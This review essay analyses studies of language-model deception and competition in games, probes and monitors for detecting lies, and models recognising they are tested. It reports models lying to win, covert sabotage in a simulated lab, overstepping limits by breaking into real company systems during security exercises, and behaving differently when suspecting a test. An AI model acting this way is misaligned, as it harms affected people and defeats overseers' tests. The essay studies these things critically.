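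Mirakhor's (2026) thesis includes AmongUs-X, a set of more than 8,700 games with 21 families of models. Players report what they believe at fixed points during each meeting. These reports come closer to testing for deception than a win rate does, because an imposter whose alibi makes the others less suspicious has deceived them even if it later loses.

Failures can be as misleading as wins. In one MineAmongUs meeting, someone claimed that a player called James was dead. James, an imposter running on Qwen3.5-9B, objected: "I am James, I am the Imposter". The model was trying to defend itself and gave away its role, but out of context the line would look like a confession. In another game, the same model called off a kill, which a viewer could have taken for mercy. The model's stated reason was that it had seen Herobrine, a ghost from Minecraft folklore who wasn't in the game.

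### Vague talk or outright lies

Most earlier studies of language models in *Among Us* used only text. *AMONGAGENTS* (2024) introduced the simulator that several of them build on. It assigned personalities to the players and found that the models understood the rules but needed better strategies for deception.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, removed the personalities and gave the models only the rules. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated each one with a "Deception Elo", adapted from the rating system used in chess. If an imposter has rating R and the crewmates average C, its expected score is

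E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the imposter's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An imposter rated 1,500 gains 16 points for beating crewmates whose average rating is also 1,500, while one rated 1,700 gains only about 8 for beating the same crewmates. The calculation doesn't include anything said during the game, so this rating too measures winning.

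Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings than the other models as imposters but were not much better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso infer that AI is getting better at deception faster than at detecting it. The strong correlation between performance in the two roles in MineAmongUs is evidence against this. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a game with physical movement demands similar skills from both roles, which might explain the difference. The two studies also used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

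Another disagreement is about how imposters deceive in conversation. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with one model, Llama 3.2. They used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving something out) and equivocation (being vague or noncommittal). Equivocation accounted for 91.2% and falsification for 2.2%. They suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but leaves room for ambiguity.

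The MineAmongUs figures are almost exactly the reverse. The judge labelled 4,492 verbal acts in the 192 games, 92% of them as falsification and 1.4% as equivocation.

Part of the difference comes from how the categories are defined. Ahn and colleagues count hedged statements, such as a suggestion to skip the vote, as concealment, and accusing an innocent player as falsification. But even if all their concealment counted as equivocation, the total would be only 8%. The larger cause may be that Milkowski and Weninger list no label for an honest remark, and their charts show types of deception for crewmates as well as imposters. Nearly all the statements in their games were suggestions or requests, like proposing that everyone check a certain room. If the classifier had to label these as some type of deception, equivocation was the obvious choice, and the 91.2% would include a lot of ordinary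 vague conversation.

Gemini's labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because one label covers nine statements in ten, and a classifier that always chose that label would also agree with people much of the time. Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out, which the paper interprets as a response to social pressure. But games with more votes also have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind. No type of deception predicted who won.

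The text-only result is therefore weak evidence that language models avoid outright lies. In MineAmongUs, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B readily told such lies when their role called for it.

### Detecting the lie or detecting the role

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether deception can be detected from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a linear probe, which calculates a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. In one version, the training examples contrasted a model pretending to be honest with one pretending to be dishonest, and included nothing about *Among Us*. They then applied the probe to the game.

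The probe was evaluated by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5, and this probe reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. A probe that carried over from such simple examples to a long game would be useful for monitoring.

However, the paper describes its deception label as "very correlated with the 'Impostor' label", and the text the model processed included its role. A probe that only recognised an impostor's instructions would have scored almost as well. The lower figure for lying fits this explanation, since impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust.

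To show whether a probe detects lying or only the speaker's role, a test needs imposters who tell the truth and crewmates who lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts statements from the same game by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false. Crewmates lied so rarely that all 1,616 examples of lying crewmates come from replays in which the model was told to assert a particular falsehood. If a probe flags those statements but not the truthful imposters' statements, it is detecting more than the role, though it might still be detecting the instruction to lie.

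A monitor with a very high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents that use tools under pressure, outside any game. Its probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1%, it caught 18.9%. A company that checks millions of turns a day would need a very low rate of false alarms, so these detection rates matter more in practice than the AUROC.

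### Agents told to mislead travellers

An assigned deceiver's role need not involve killing. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 Blue agents tried to reach their destinations and 100 Red agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. Blue agents didn't know who was Red. All the agents started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

The researchers trained both sides over ten rounds with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples marked as desirable or undesirable, not ranked pairs of answers. The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% before training to 57.3% in the last round. The share that visited a billboard was lowest in round eight, at 70.7%.

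The Blue agents turned down more than 90% of the Red agents' billboard suggestions when they received them, although their visits to the billboards look like successful manipulation. Sinha and colleagues attribute the visits to delayed or indirect influence, but their measure counts every billboard visit, including those by agents that got lost. A comparison with no Red agents, or with Red agents that gave random directions, would show how many visits the persuasion caused.

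Three language models also rated how well travellers resisted manipulation. Their ratings agreed poorly, scoring 0.204 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more, at 0.648, on whether a traveller was heading purposefully towards its goal. The simulation is therefore better evidence about navigation than about deceit. It also gives little sign that the Red agents learned to deceive better, because their measured influence fell slightly in the rounds where the Blue agents did best.

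### Skill and willingness

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that the deception in their game emerges naturally, because they gave the models only the rules and never told them to lie. Models did need skill to work out that a killer should lie and to produce a plausible alibi, but the rules made lying the obvious way to win. The same study found that crewmates, who had little to gain from lying, almost never did. Since lying depended on the assigned role, neither the killers' lies nor the crewmates' truthfulness shows whether the models are disposed to be honest.

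Games with assigned roles can still provide evidence about ability. They can show whether a model keeps its story consistent, whether it deceives by making false statements or by pretending to work, and whether a probe or another player can catch it. Developers can also use an imposter's lies to test how well a monitor handles a capable liar. A low score is harder to interpret, since an imposter may lose because it is reluctant to deceive, because it deceives clumsily, or because the crewmates work fast.

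A model's skill as an imposter may not be a good predictor of its honesty outside the game. Ahn and colleagues compared the imposter win rates of 12 models with their scores on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure. More honest models won slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Gemma 4 26B and Kimi K2.5 had similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, yet won 36.5% and 66.7% of their games. A comparison of only 12 models could miss a moderate relationship, and win rate is a crude measure of deceptive skill. Still, the result gives no reason to use either measure in place of the other.

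To measure an agent's willingness to deceive, a test must let it gain from deceiving but also do well honestly, and must not assign it the role of deceiver. *LieCraft*, by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, moves towards this with a hidden-role game in which agents choose whether to defect. *DecepEval* (2026) tests deception outside games. It pairs neutral versions of professional tasks with versions that add pressure or an incentive to deceive, so that each model has its own baseline. The added pressure and incentives increased deception even in models that rarely deceived without them.

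*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) also uses Minecraft but doesn't assign anyone the role of deceiver. One of four players knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. Under a broad definition of deception that includes withholding the warning, eight models behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. These differences come closer to measuring willingness to deceive than an imposter's win rate does, although the game still rewards players for keeping a safe room to themselves.

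## Cooperation and competition for resources when no one is told to deceive

Imposters in *Among Us* have to work against the other players. Agents that share a goal don't, and agents that share a limited resource can choose how to divide it. Minecraft researchers have mostly studied shared goals. The better evidence on conflicts over resources comes from much simpler simulators, which aren't open-world games but let experimenters set exactly what an agent gains by taking more.

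### Cooking and building in MineCollab

In MineCollab, a set of tests that White and colleagues built on Mindcraft, groups of two to five agents cook meals, craft items or build from a blueprint. In one cooking task, Andy and Jill had to make a cooked rabbit and a mushroom stew, then put both dishes in one character's inventory. According to Jill's memory summary, she had a brown mushroom and was waiting for a red one. Andy gave her the red one and she tried to craft the stew, but got a message that she lacked the ingredients. She then found and picked a brown mushroom, made the stew and gave both dishes to Andy.

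In a building task, no agent has all the materials or tools. One may be able to work only with stone and another only with wood. A command compares the blueprint with the current structure and lists the missing blocks with their coordinates. The agent then walks over and places them. The score measures how closely the result matches the blueprint.

| Average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
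|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Crafting | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Building | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five. Success also fell by roughly 15 percentage points when agents had to explain a plan to each other. In the cooking version of that test, an agent might have the recipe for a baked potato but be responsible for the cake, so it had to ask its partner for instructions.

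None of this shows that the agents were unwilling to cooperate. They shared a goal, their prompts told them to share, and no agent gained by keeping something back. A larger group has more to keep track of, such as who is making the stew, who has the only milk and whose turn it is at the furnace. The scaffold adds to the difficulty by limiting conversations to two agents at a time, so a group of five has to pass news along in pairs. Testing a version with a group chat would show how much of the drop comes from this limit.

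Several failures in the transcripts would look like selfishness in a short video. Three agents needed sugar cane for a cake, and Andy kept asking Jill for it when Bob had it. In another run, Jill had the coal needed for a campfire, but Andy, who had the plan, never asked her for it, and she went off to make charcoal. In a building task, one agent laid a stone floor and others tore it up. Training on successful runs by the 70-billion-parameter model raised a small Llama model's scores from 0.01 to 0.18 in cooking and from 0.00 to 0.28 in crafting. The small model had lacked a skill, though that skill may have been command syntax as much as teamwork.

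Other Minecraft test sets also give agents common goals. *TeamCraft* (2024) has them build, clear, farm and smelt from instructions that combine text and images. VillagerBench, introduced in *VillagerAgent* (2024), includes construction, cooking and escape rooms. MineLand (2024) comes closer to a conflict of interest, because its agents have limited senses and physical needs such as food. But in their comparison of platforms, White and colleagues don't credit it with quantitative tests of collaboration.

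### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulator in which taking more of a shared resource can hurt everyone. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

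Suppose all five catch the same amount every month:

| Catch per fisher | Stock after month 1 | After month 2 | After month 3 | Each fisher's total over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 12 tons | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 tons | 0 | – | – | 20 |

In the third month of the middle row, the fishers want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so they get 8 each. Most of the models produced the result in the bottom row, emptying the lake in the first month and earning an average of 20 tons per agent.

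The prompt gives each agent the aim of earning as much as possible "in the long run over many months". By that standard, emptying the lake is a serious mistake, because it earns a sixth of what restraint would. An agent that overfished alone would also earn less than it would through shared restraint. If one fisher took 30 tons a month while the others took 10, the lake would be empty after two months. The prompt allowed any catch from 0 to 100 tons, so nothing forced the agents to overfish.

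Poor reasoning explains the result better than greed does. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate problems about the simulation, including how much a single agent should harvest. Even the best models chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Accuracy on these problems accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long their communities survived. Discussion helped the agents settle on a limit. When the researchers removed discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%.

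The best models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, kept the lake alive for all 12 months in each of their five fishery runs. GPT-4o was more cautious than it needed to be, and its agents caught 71 tons each out of a possible 120, or about 6 a month. The rules in the prompt include an example in which five fishermen catch 30 tons in total, also 6 each, and the lake recovers fully. The match may be a coincidence, since GPT-4-turbo's agents saw the same example and caught about 9 tons a month each. Changing the example to 45 tons would be an easy way to test whether it influenced GPT-4o's catch.

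The researchers also started some runs with only four GPT-4o agents and, after three months, added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Across all the scenarios, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. Because the newcomer was instructed to be selfish, these runs test how well the other four cope with a selfish agent. In one run, they persuaded it to catch less.

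### The same sums with sheep

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners share a river that they pollute. GPT-4-turbo never lost the lake, but it lost the pasture after two months in all five runs. If the story made no difference, the probability of a split this complete in this direction would be 1 in 252. Claude 3 Opus showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, keeping the pasture in four runs out of five and the lake in three.

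Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because it involves two quantities, sheep and grass, while the fishery involves only fish. That may be right, but a researcher who tested GPT-4-turbo in only one of these scenarios would have concluded that it manages shared resources reliably if they had chosen the fishery, or recklessly if they had chosen the pasture.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It told agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Communities survived four months longer on average. Because the sentence included the correct limit, it may have worked either by encouraging moral reflection or by doing the calculation for weak models. Testing a version that stated how much the lake could lose each month,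 without mentioning everyone else's behaviour, would help show which explanation is right.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery scenario with three runs per set-up. Large models sustained the fish stock with or without the extra sentence, and smaller models failed without it, which fits the idea that the sentence makes up for poor arithmetic. In groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it. A weak model that can't work out the limit can still copy a number from the chat. The replication didn't repeat the original pasture or pollution scenarios, so GPT-4-turbo's trouble in the pasture scenario remains a single result. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on GovSim to study self-government.

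### Attacking when food runs out

The fishers in GovSim can't starve or fight. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed language model agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it reached zero, much as agents in Emergence World die without credits. They could gather, share, reproduce or attack. When resources were plentiful, they shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. The models that killed for resources included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

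The comparison with plentiful conditions shows that the mere availability of an attack command doesn't explain the agents' attacks. But the more severe the scarcity, the less an attack reveals about preference. If there isn't enough food for two, an agent that doesn't attack may starve, and no peaceful option lets both survive. The most informative setting would have scarce but sufficient food, and a script that never attacks would already have survived in it.

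In another test, where the agents had to fetch treasure, compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed a lethal zone. The researchers interpret this as a sign of survival instincts absorbed in training. The drop could also reflect ordinary task planning, since an agent that dies on the way doesn't deliver the treasure. Refusing to cross even when dying would complete the task would be better evidence that an agent valued staying alive for its own sake.

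### Threats that nobody carried out

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that combines a shared resource with war. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini each manage polluting industry, green industry and an army for up to 40 turns. Industry and armies use up a common biosphere, and if it runs out, everybody loses. Agents can win together by lasting until the end, or alone by eliminating all the others. For example, an agent with 8 army units that attacks a neighbour with 5 loses 5, keeps 3 and can steal up to 3 units of industry.

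The experimenters also told the agents that they could regenerate the biosphere, which was impossible. If an agent used up the biosphere while trying to restore it, that is weak evidence of greed.

In most versions, agents announced whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent's action didn't match it. Without permission to lie, agents made false announcements 44% of the time. When the prompt allowed lying, the figure rose to 65%.

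The 44% is an upper limit on unprompted lying because it includes changes of mind. Between the announcement and the attack, neighbours build armies, fight and sometimes disappear from the game, so an honest agent might well choose a new target. To get a baseline for these honest changes, researchers could run a script that announces its best current target each turn, then attacks whichever target is best a turn later.

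The 21-point rise is better evidence of deliberate deception, since agents should change their minds about as often in both versions. Most of the rise came from agents announcing one target and attacking another. This went from 17% to 34% of announcements, but the prompt allowed this kind of lie. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Since that would be the most harmful lie in the game, the headline figure makes these agents seem more treacherous than they were.

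The starting stock of biosphere determined how scarce resources were. Twenty agents begin with 5 units of polluting industry each, so if each unit uses one unit of biosphere per turn, they start by consuming 100 a turn. At that rate, a stock of 2,000 lasts 20 turns and a stock of 10,000 outlasts the game. In a test with five runs per condition, all the communities that started with 2,000 died out and all those that started with 10,000 survived. Scarcity didn't make extinction inevitable, because agents could convert polluting industry to green, but they normally couldn't see how much biosphere was left.

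When the researchers revealed the stock, agents that started with 10,000 preserved 57% of it instead of 73%. Among agents that started with 2,000, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run. The paper's abstract says that revealing the stock reduced depletion, but depletion increased at the higher starting level. The overall rate of false announcements hardly changed.

Information about neighbours had a larger effect. Agents that could see their neighbours' holdings attacked almost three times as often as agents that couldn't. The agents without this information weren't necessarily more peaceful, just as the Minecraft agents that tried to kill but couldn't find their victims weren't.

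Bhandary and colleagues also tried agents that followed fixed rules. Some of the many random settings they sampled reproduced the overall change in resources over time and the rate of attacks, but not GPT-5-mini's responses to changes in its prompt. The attack totals alone are therefore weak evidence about the language model, and the differences in its behavior between prompts are more useful.

### Private plans and public promises

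A record of what an agent planned before it spoke helps distinguish a lie from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six economic games for ten rounds. In each round, agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all much newer than those in GovSim. Each group played 20 times.

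In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all five order cheap dishes, each gets 5 − 2 = 3 points. If one orders the expensive dish, the bill is 16, each pays 3.2, and that diner gets 6.8 points while the others get 1.8. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each gets 2. Whatever the others order, a diner gets 3.8 more points by ordering the expensive dish.

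The shared lake in this study is simpler than GovSim's. Each fisher takes 0 to 5 fish, and if the total exceeds 15, nobody gets anything. In a third game, Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Players receive three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own, so nobody gains by promising more than they deliver. The table gives the share of broken announcements, followed by the average payoff per round, for groups running on a single model.

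| Game (payoff if all cooperate fully) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (3) | 96.7%; 2.00 | 26.7%; 2.00 | 98.4%; 2.99 |
| Shared lake (3) | 74.2%; 1.12 | 53.8%; 1.15 | 10.1%; 2.05 |
| Weakest Link (5) | 15.3%; 0.62 | 0%; 5.00 | 25.0%; 2.44 |

Not every broken announcement is deceptive. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Their 98.4% rate of broken announcements is the highest figure in the table, but their switch lowered everyone's bill. GPT-5.2's agents usually ordered the expensive dish, and when they falsely promised to order the cheap one, they were trying to profit from the others' trust.

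Claude's agents all made false announcements in the first round, but did so in only 6% of cases in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish and were no more cooperative, but they mostly began to announce their orders truthfully. They earned 2 points a round throughout, so they could have been honest from the start without losing points, though they couldn't have known in the first round that their promises wouldn't persuade anyone.

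The prompt encouraged the behaviour without asking for it. The rules end with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", so the expensive dish is the right order in any single round. The planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, and points out that the plan is private. Later, the agent has to choose its "ACTUAL action". A model could easily take all this as a hint that what it says and what it does may differ. Shi and colleagues propose future work on explicit instructions about what an announcement means. They also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

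The agents' private plans show that counting every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie can overstate deception. At the shared lake, GPT-5.2's agents broke 74.2% of their announcements, but in 34.0% of all cases the private plan had not included the deviation. Nearly half of the deviations that Bhandary and colleagues would have counted as lies were therefore not planned in advance.

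The results from the lake also reverse the pattern from GovSim, where stronger models usually took better care of the resource. In the first round, Claude's agents took too many fish in all 20 runs and got nothing. The engine didn't force them to, since the five agents could safely have taken three fish each. Llama's agents took about two each and earned nearly twice as much over the ten rounds as the other models' agents. The stronger models could surely do the arithmetic, so a miscalculation is unlikely. More probably, each agent tried to take a little more than its share and assumed that the others wouldn't. This is one of the clearest cases in this section of agents taking more when a workable alternative existed, although the prompt had told them to maximise their payout.

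Honesty also depended more on the game than on the model. Claude's agents kept every promise in Weakest Link, where lying gained them nothing, but broke 61.9% of their promises in a game where one player had to volunteer to take a loss for the rest. A Minecraft task in which agents have nothing to gain by lying would probably make the same model look perfectly trustworthy.

### A fair test in Minecraft

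A Minecraft version could use a wheat field. A loaf takes three wheat, so five characters who need a loaf a day need 15 wheat between them. The experimenters could make the field yield 30 wheat a day, exactly 15, or only 9. With 30, a character that takes ten and leaves others short is clearly taking more than its task requires. With 9, somebody goes hungry whatever happens, and the same act is much harder to interpret. To support conclusions like those from the simpler games, the study would also need several controls:

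- Scripted characters that take three wheat each and survive, to prove that restraint works. The experimenters would have to switch off Mindcraft's automatic routines for collecting items and fighting, or those could produce the result.
- A test of each model alone, to check that it can harvest three wheat and stop, and that it can work out what happens if everyone takes four. GovSim's separate reasoning problems are a good model for this.
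- Several versions of the goal, such as "make a loaf each day" and "maximise your wheat", with the field unchanged. The same task in a different story, such as collecting fish, would show whether the wording matters as much as it did for GPT-4-turbo.
- For lying, a log of what each character knew, said and did. Some runs should ask for a private plan and others shouldn't, because the question itself may suggest deceiving people.

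*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one goal can matter. The study used Werewolf, a game with hidden killers, and changed one player's objective without changing its role. The Doctor can protect one player each night. With the usual goal of helping the village, a Doctor running on Gemma 4 31B protected itself 15.3% of the time. When its goal was only to stay alive, it protected itself 70.3% of the time. With GPT-5 mini, the rate rose from 9.1% to 23.7%. Researchers who gave Minecraft agents only the survival goal could easily mistake obedience for an instinct to survive.

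None of the Minecraft studies described so far has all these controls. MineCollab varies the size of the group and who has the plan, and scores the results automatically, but its agents have nothing to compete over. MineLand gives its agents needs, so researchers could naturally vary the food supply there. *Four Bridges*, the game with one deadly room, already puts the players' interests in conflict. A version with enough safe rooms for everyone would show how many models still kept quiet.

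## Whether conduct in a game predicts conduct elsewhere

A fair test with a shared wheat field would show which models take more than their share in Minecraft. That result would matter much more if it helped predict how the same models treat a shared budget or another team's files.

There is good reason to doubt that a language model's conduct in a game predicts its conduct elsewhere. Models are trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, and their prompts usually name it, so they can identify it as a game. Honest people bluff at poker and blow up their friends' castles in Minecraft. This doesn't suggest that they would cheat a customer, because the players have agreed to rules that allow such behavior. A model trained on human writing has probably learned this distinction too. It may steal wheat because human players do, or share wheat because it is playing a friendly villager. On this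 view, neither act shows what the model would do when its actions have real consequences.

When Yonatan Cale proposed testing alignment in Minecraft, a commenter replied that being a bit of a jerk is sometimes fine in a game, and that models recognize Minecraft as a game. The commenter didn't think a chatbot's default character would pull pranks unprompted, but thought the point worth remembering for tests that move away from ordinary requests for help. Cale answered that he had an assistant in mind. He said he would listen if a company argued that a jerk is more fun to play with and that people should install one on their phones, but he would be surprised to hear that argument.

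I think Cale's reply works for his own example. The player who asks for wood hasn't agreed to lose a tree house, and the hours spent building it were real. The reply works less well for a murder game, or for a town where every resident is a model and nobody loses anything.

The tree house also shows that a model can know it is in a game without suspecting a test, as when it helps someone on a private server. It may also suspect a test in a simulated office job, where nothing looks like a game. Researchers have studied whether models suspect a test, which they call evaluation awareness, far more than whether models know they are in a game.

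### How researchers measure whether a model recognises a test

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the requester wanted a task done or wanted to measure the model. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Across 12 models, the AUROC for telling tests from real use ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted.

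The wording of the question makes a large difference. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4's answers almost never indicated a test when the question was about the motive behind the exchange, but did at least 89% of the time when it was about the exchange's origin. One of the 20 candidate questions is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. In Minecraft the answer is nearly always no, so ordinary play would count as a test under that question.

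Another method is to read the model's written reasoning and count the runs in which it expresses suspicion. Li and colleagues cite the two 2025 figures below, which come from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that people don't want) and from Anthropic's report on a model. The 2026 figures come from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which put 12 models to work in a simulated AI laboratory, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used question answering.

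| Model | Setting | Runs with voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Tests for scheming | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Measured during training | From 20% up to 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Simulated laboratory | 12 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Simulated laboratory | 5 of 20 |
| Ten other models (2026) | Simulated laboratory | 0 to 2 of 20 each |
| 11 of 15 models (2026) | Question answering | Below 5% in every condition |

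Rates of test awareness vary so much between settings that none can be applied to a game. The counting rules would also need to change. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "simulated environment" or a "sandbox" as awareness of a test. Minecraft is a simulated environment, and players call it a sandbox game, so the rubric could count an accurate description of the game as test awareness.

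Models can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the activations of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. At the best layer in each model, this direction separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no suspicion, and scores along the direction hardly predicted which answers would (correlation below 0.19). Test questions and real messages also differ in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. Still, a log with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model took the situation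 for real.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an Anthropic model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether models recognise that they are being tested in an open-world game. The transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* are of chats and agent tasks, and most of the agent tasks are coding. In Minecraft, a useful study would measure whether a model distinguishes a player's server from a researcher's, and whether it treats houses on the two servers differently. Testing whether the model recognises the game itself would be pointless, since the prompt usually names it.

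### What happens when the belief changes

A model's recognition that it is being tested spoils the test only if that recognition affects behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments that altered this belief. In one, adding or removing a passage of reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A third steered models by changing their activations, and the effects differed between models in both direction and size.

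According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicion, and this made the model more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This pattern worries evaluators most because it means the ordinary test made the model look better than it was.

Without an intervention of this kind, it is hard to tell whether suspecting a test changes an agent's conduct. In the laboratory scenario, the agent has objected to an experiment on another model and finds that it could tamper with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, these rates are compatible with suspicion having no effect or a large one. Lynch and colleagues also point out that the model most prone to covert sabotage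 was the one that most often suspected a test, so the sabotage and the suspicion could both come from recognising the scenario as staged.

Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. The commenter worried about the second possibility in Minecraft. An agent on a test server could hold both beliefs at once, and nobody knows which would affect its behavior more.

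*GT-HarmBench* (2026) offers some evidence that game-like cues make models more selfish. It presents models with realistic stories in which several parties' choices affect one another, then adds the numerical payoffs for each choice. Adding the payoffs made models act more selfishly, and several models' cooperation depended on the absence of such cues. These text scenarios are very different from an open-world game, and a payoff table also makes the selfish option easier to find. But the underlying conflict was the same with and without the payoffs, so this is closer to a test of the objection than anything done in Minecraft.

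### Simulations that turned out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model was given a fictional target to attack and told it had no internet access, but it did because of a set-up error.

These incidents at first seemed to support the objection. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

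During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

Anthropic then returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, edited the transcript and had the model continue from there many times. When the edits added signs of a real system, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45%. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from carrying out its original plan, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

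Two other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, apparently assuming the company had agreed to take part. It went on to access the company's system in 69% of continuations, and in 67% when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct ban from the operator cut it to zero. An internal research model decided that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point, so stopping was partly luck. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that the situation was real, and never did when the sentence asserted that it was a simulation.

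Misconduct in a game is less worrying if the model can tell games from reality and behaves better when it knows its actions are real. The research model's conduct did depend on whether it believed its actions were real, but that belief was usually wrong. Opus 4.7 had the right belief but needed to be told that it lacked permission. Strong hints that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, so for that model at least, the claim that it thought it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse than the cause of its conduct.

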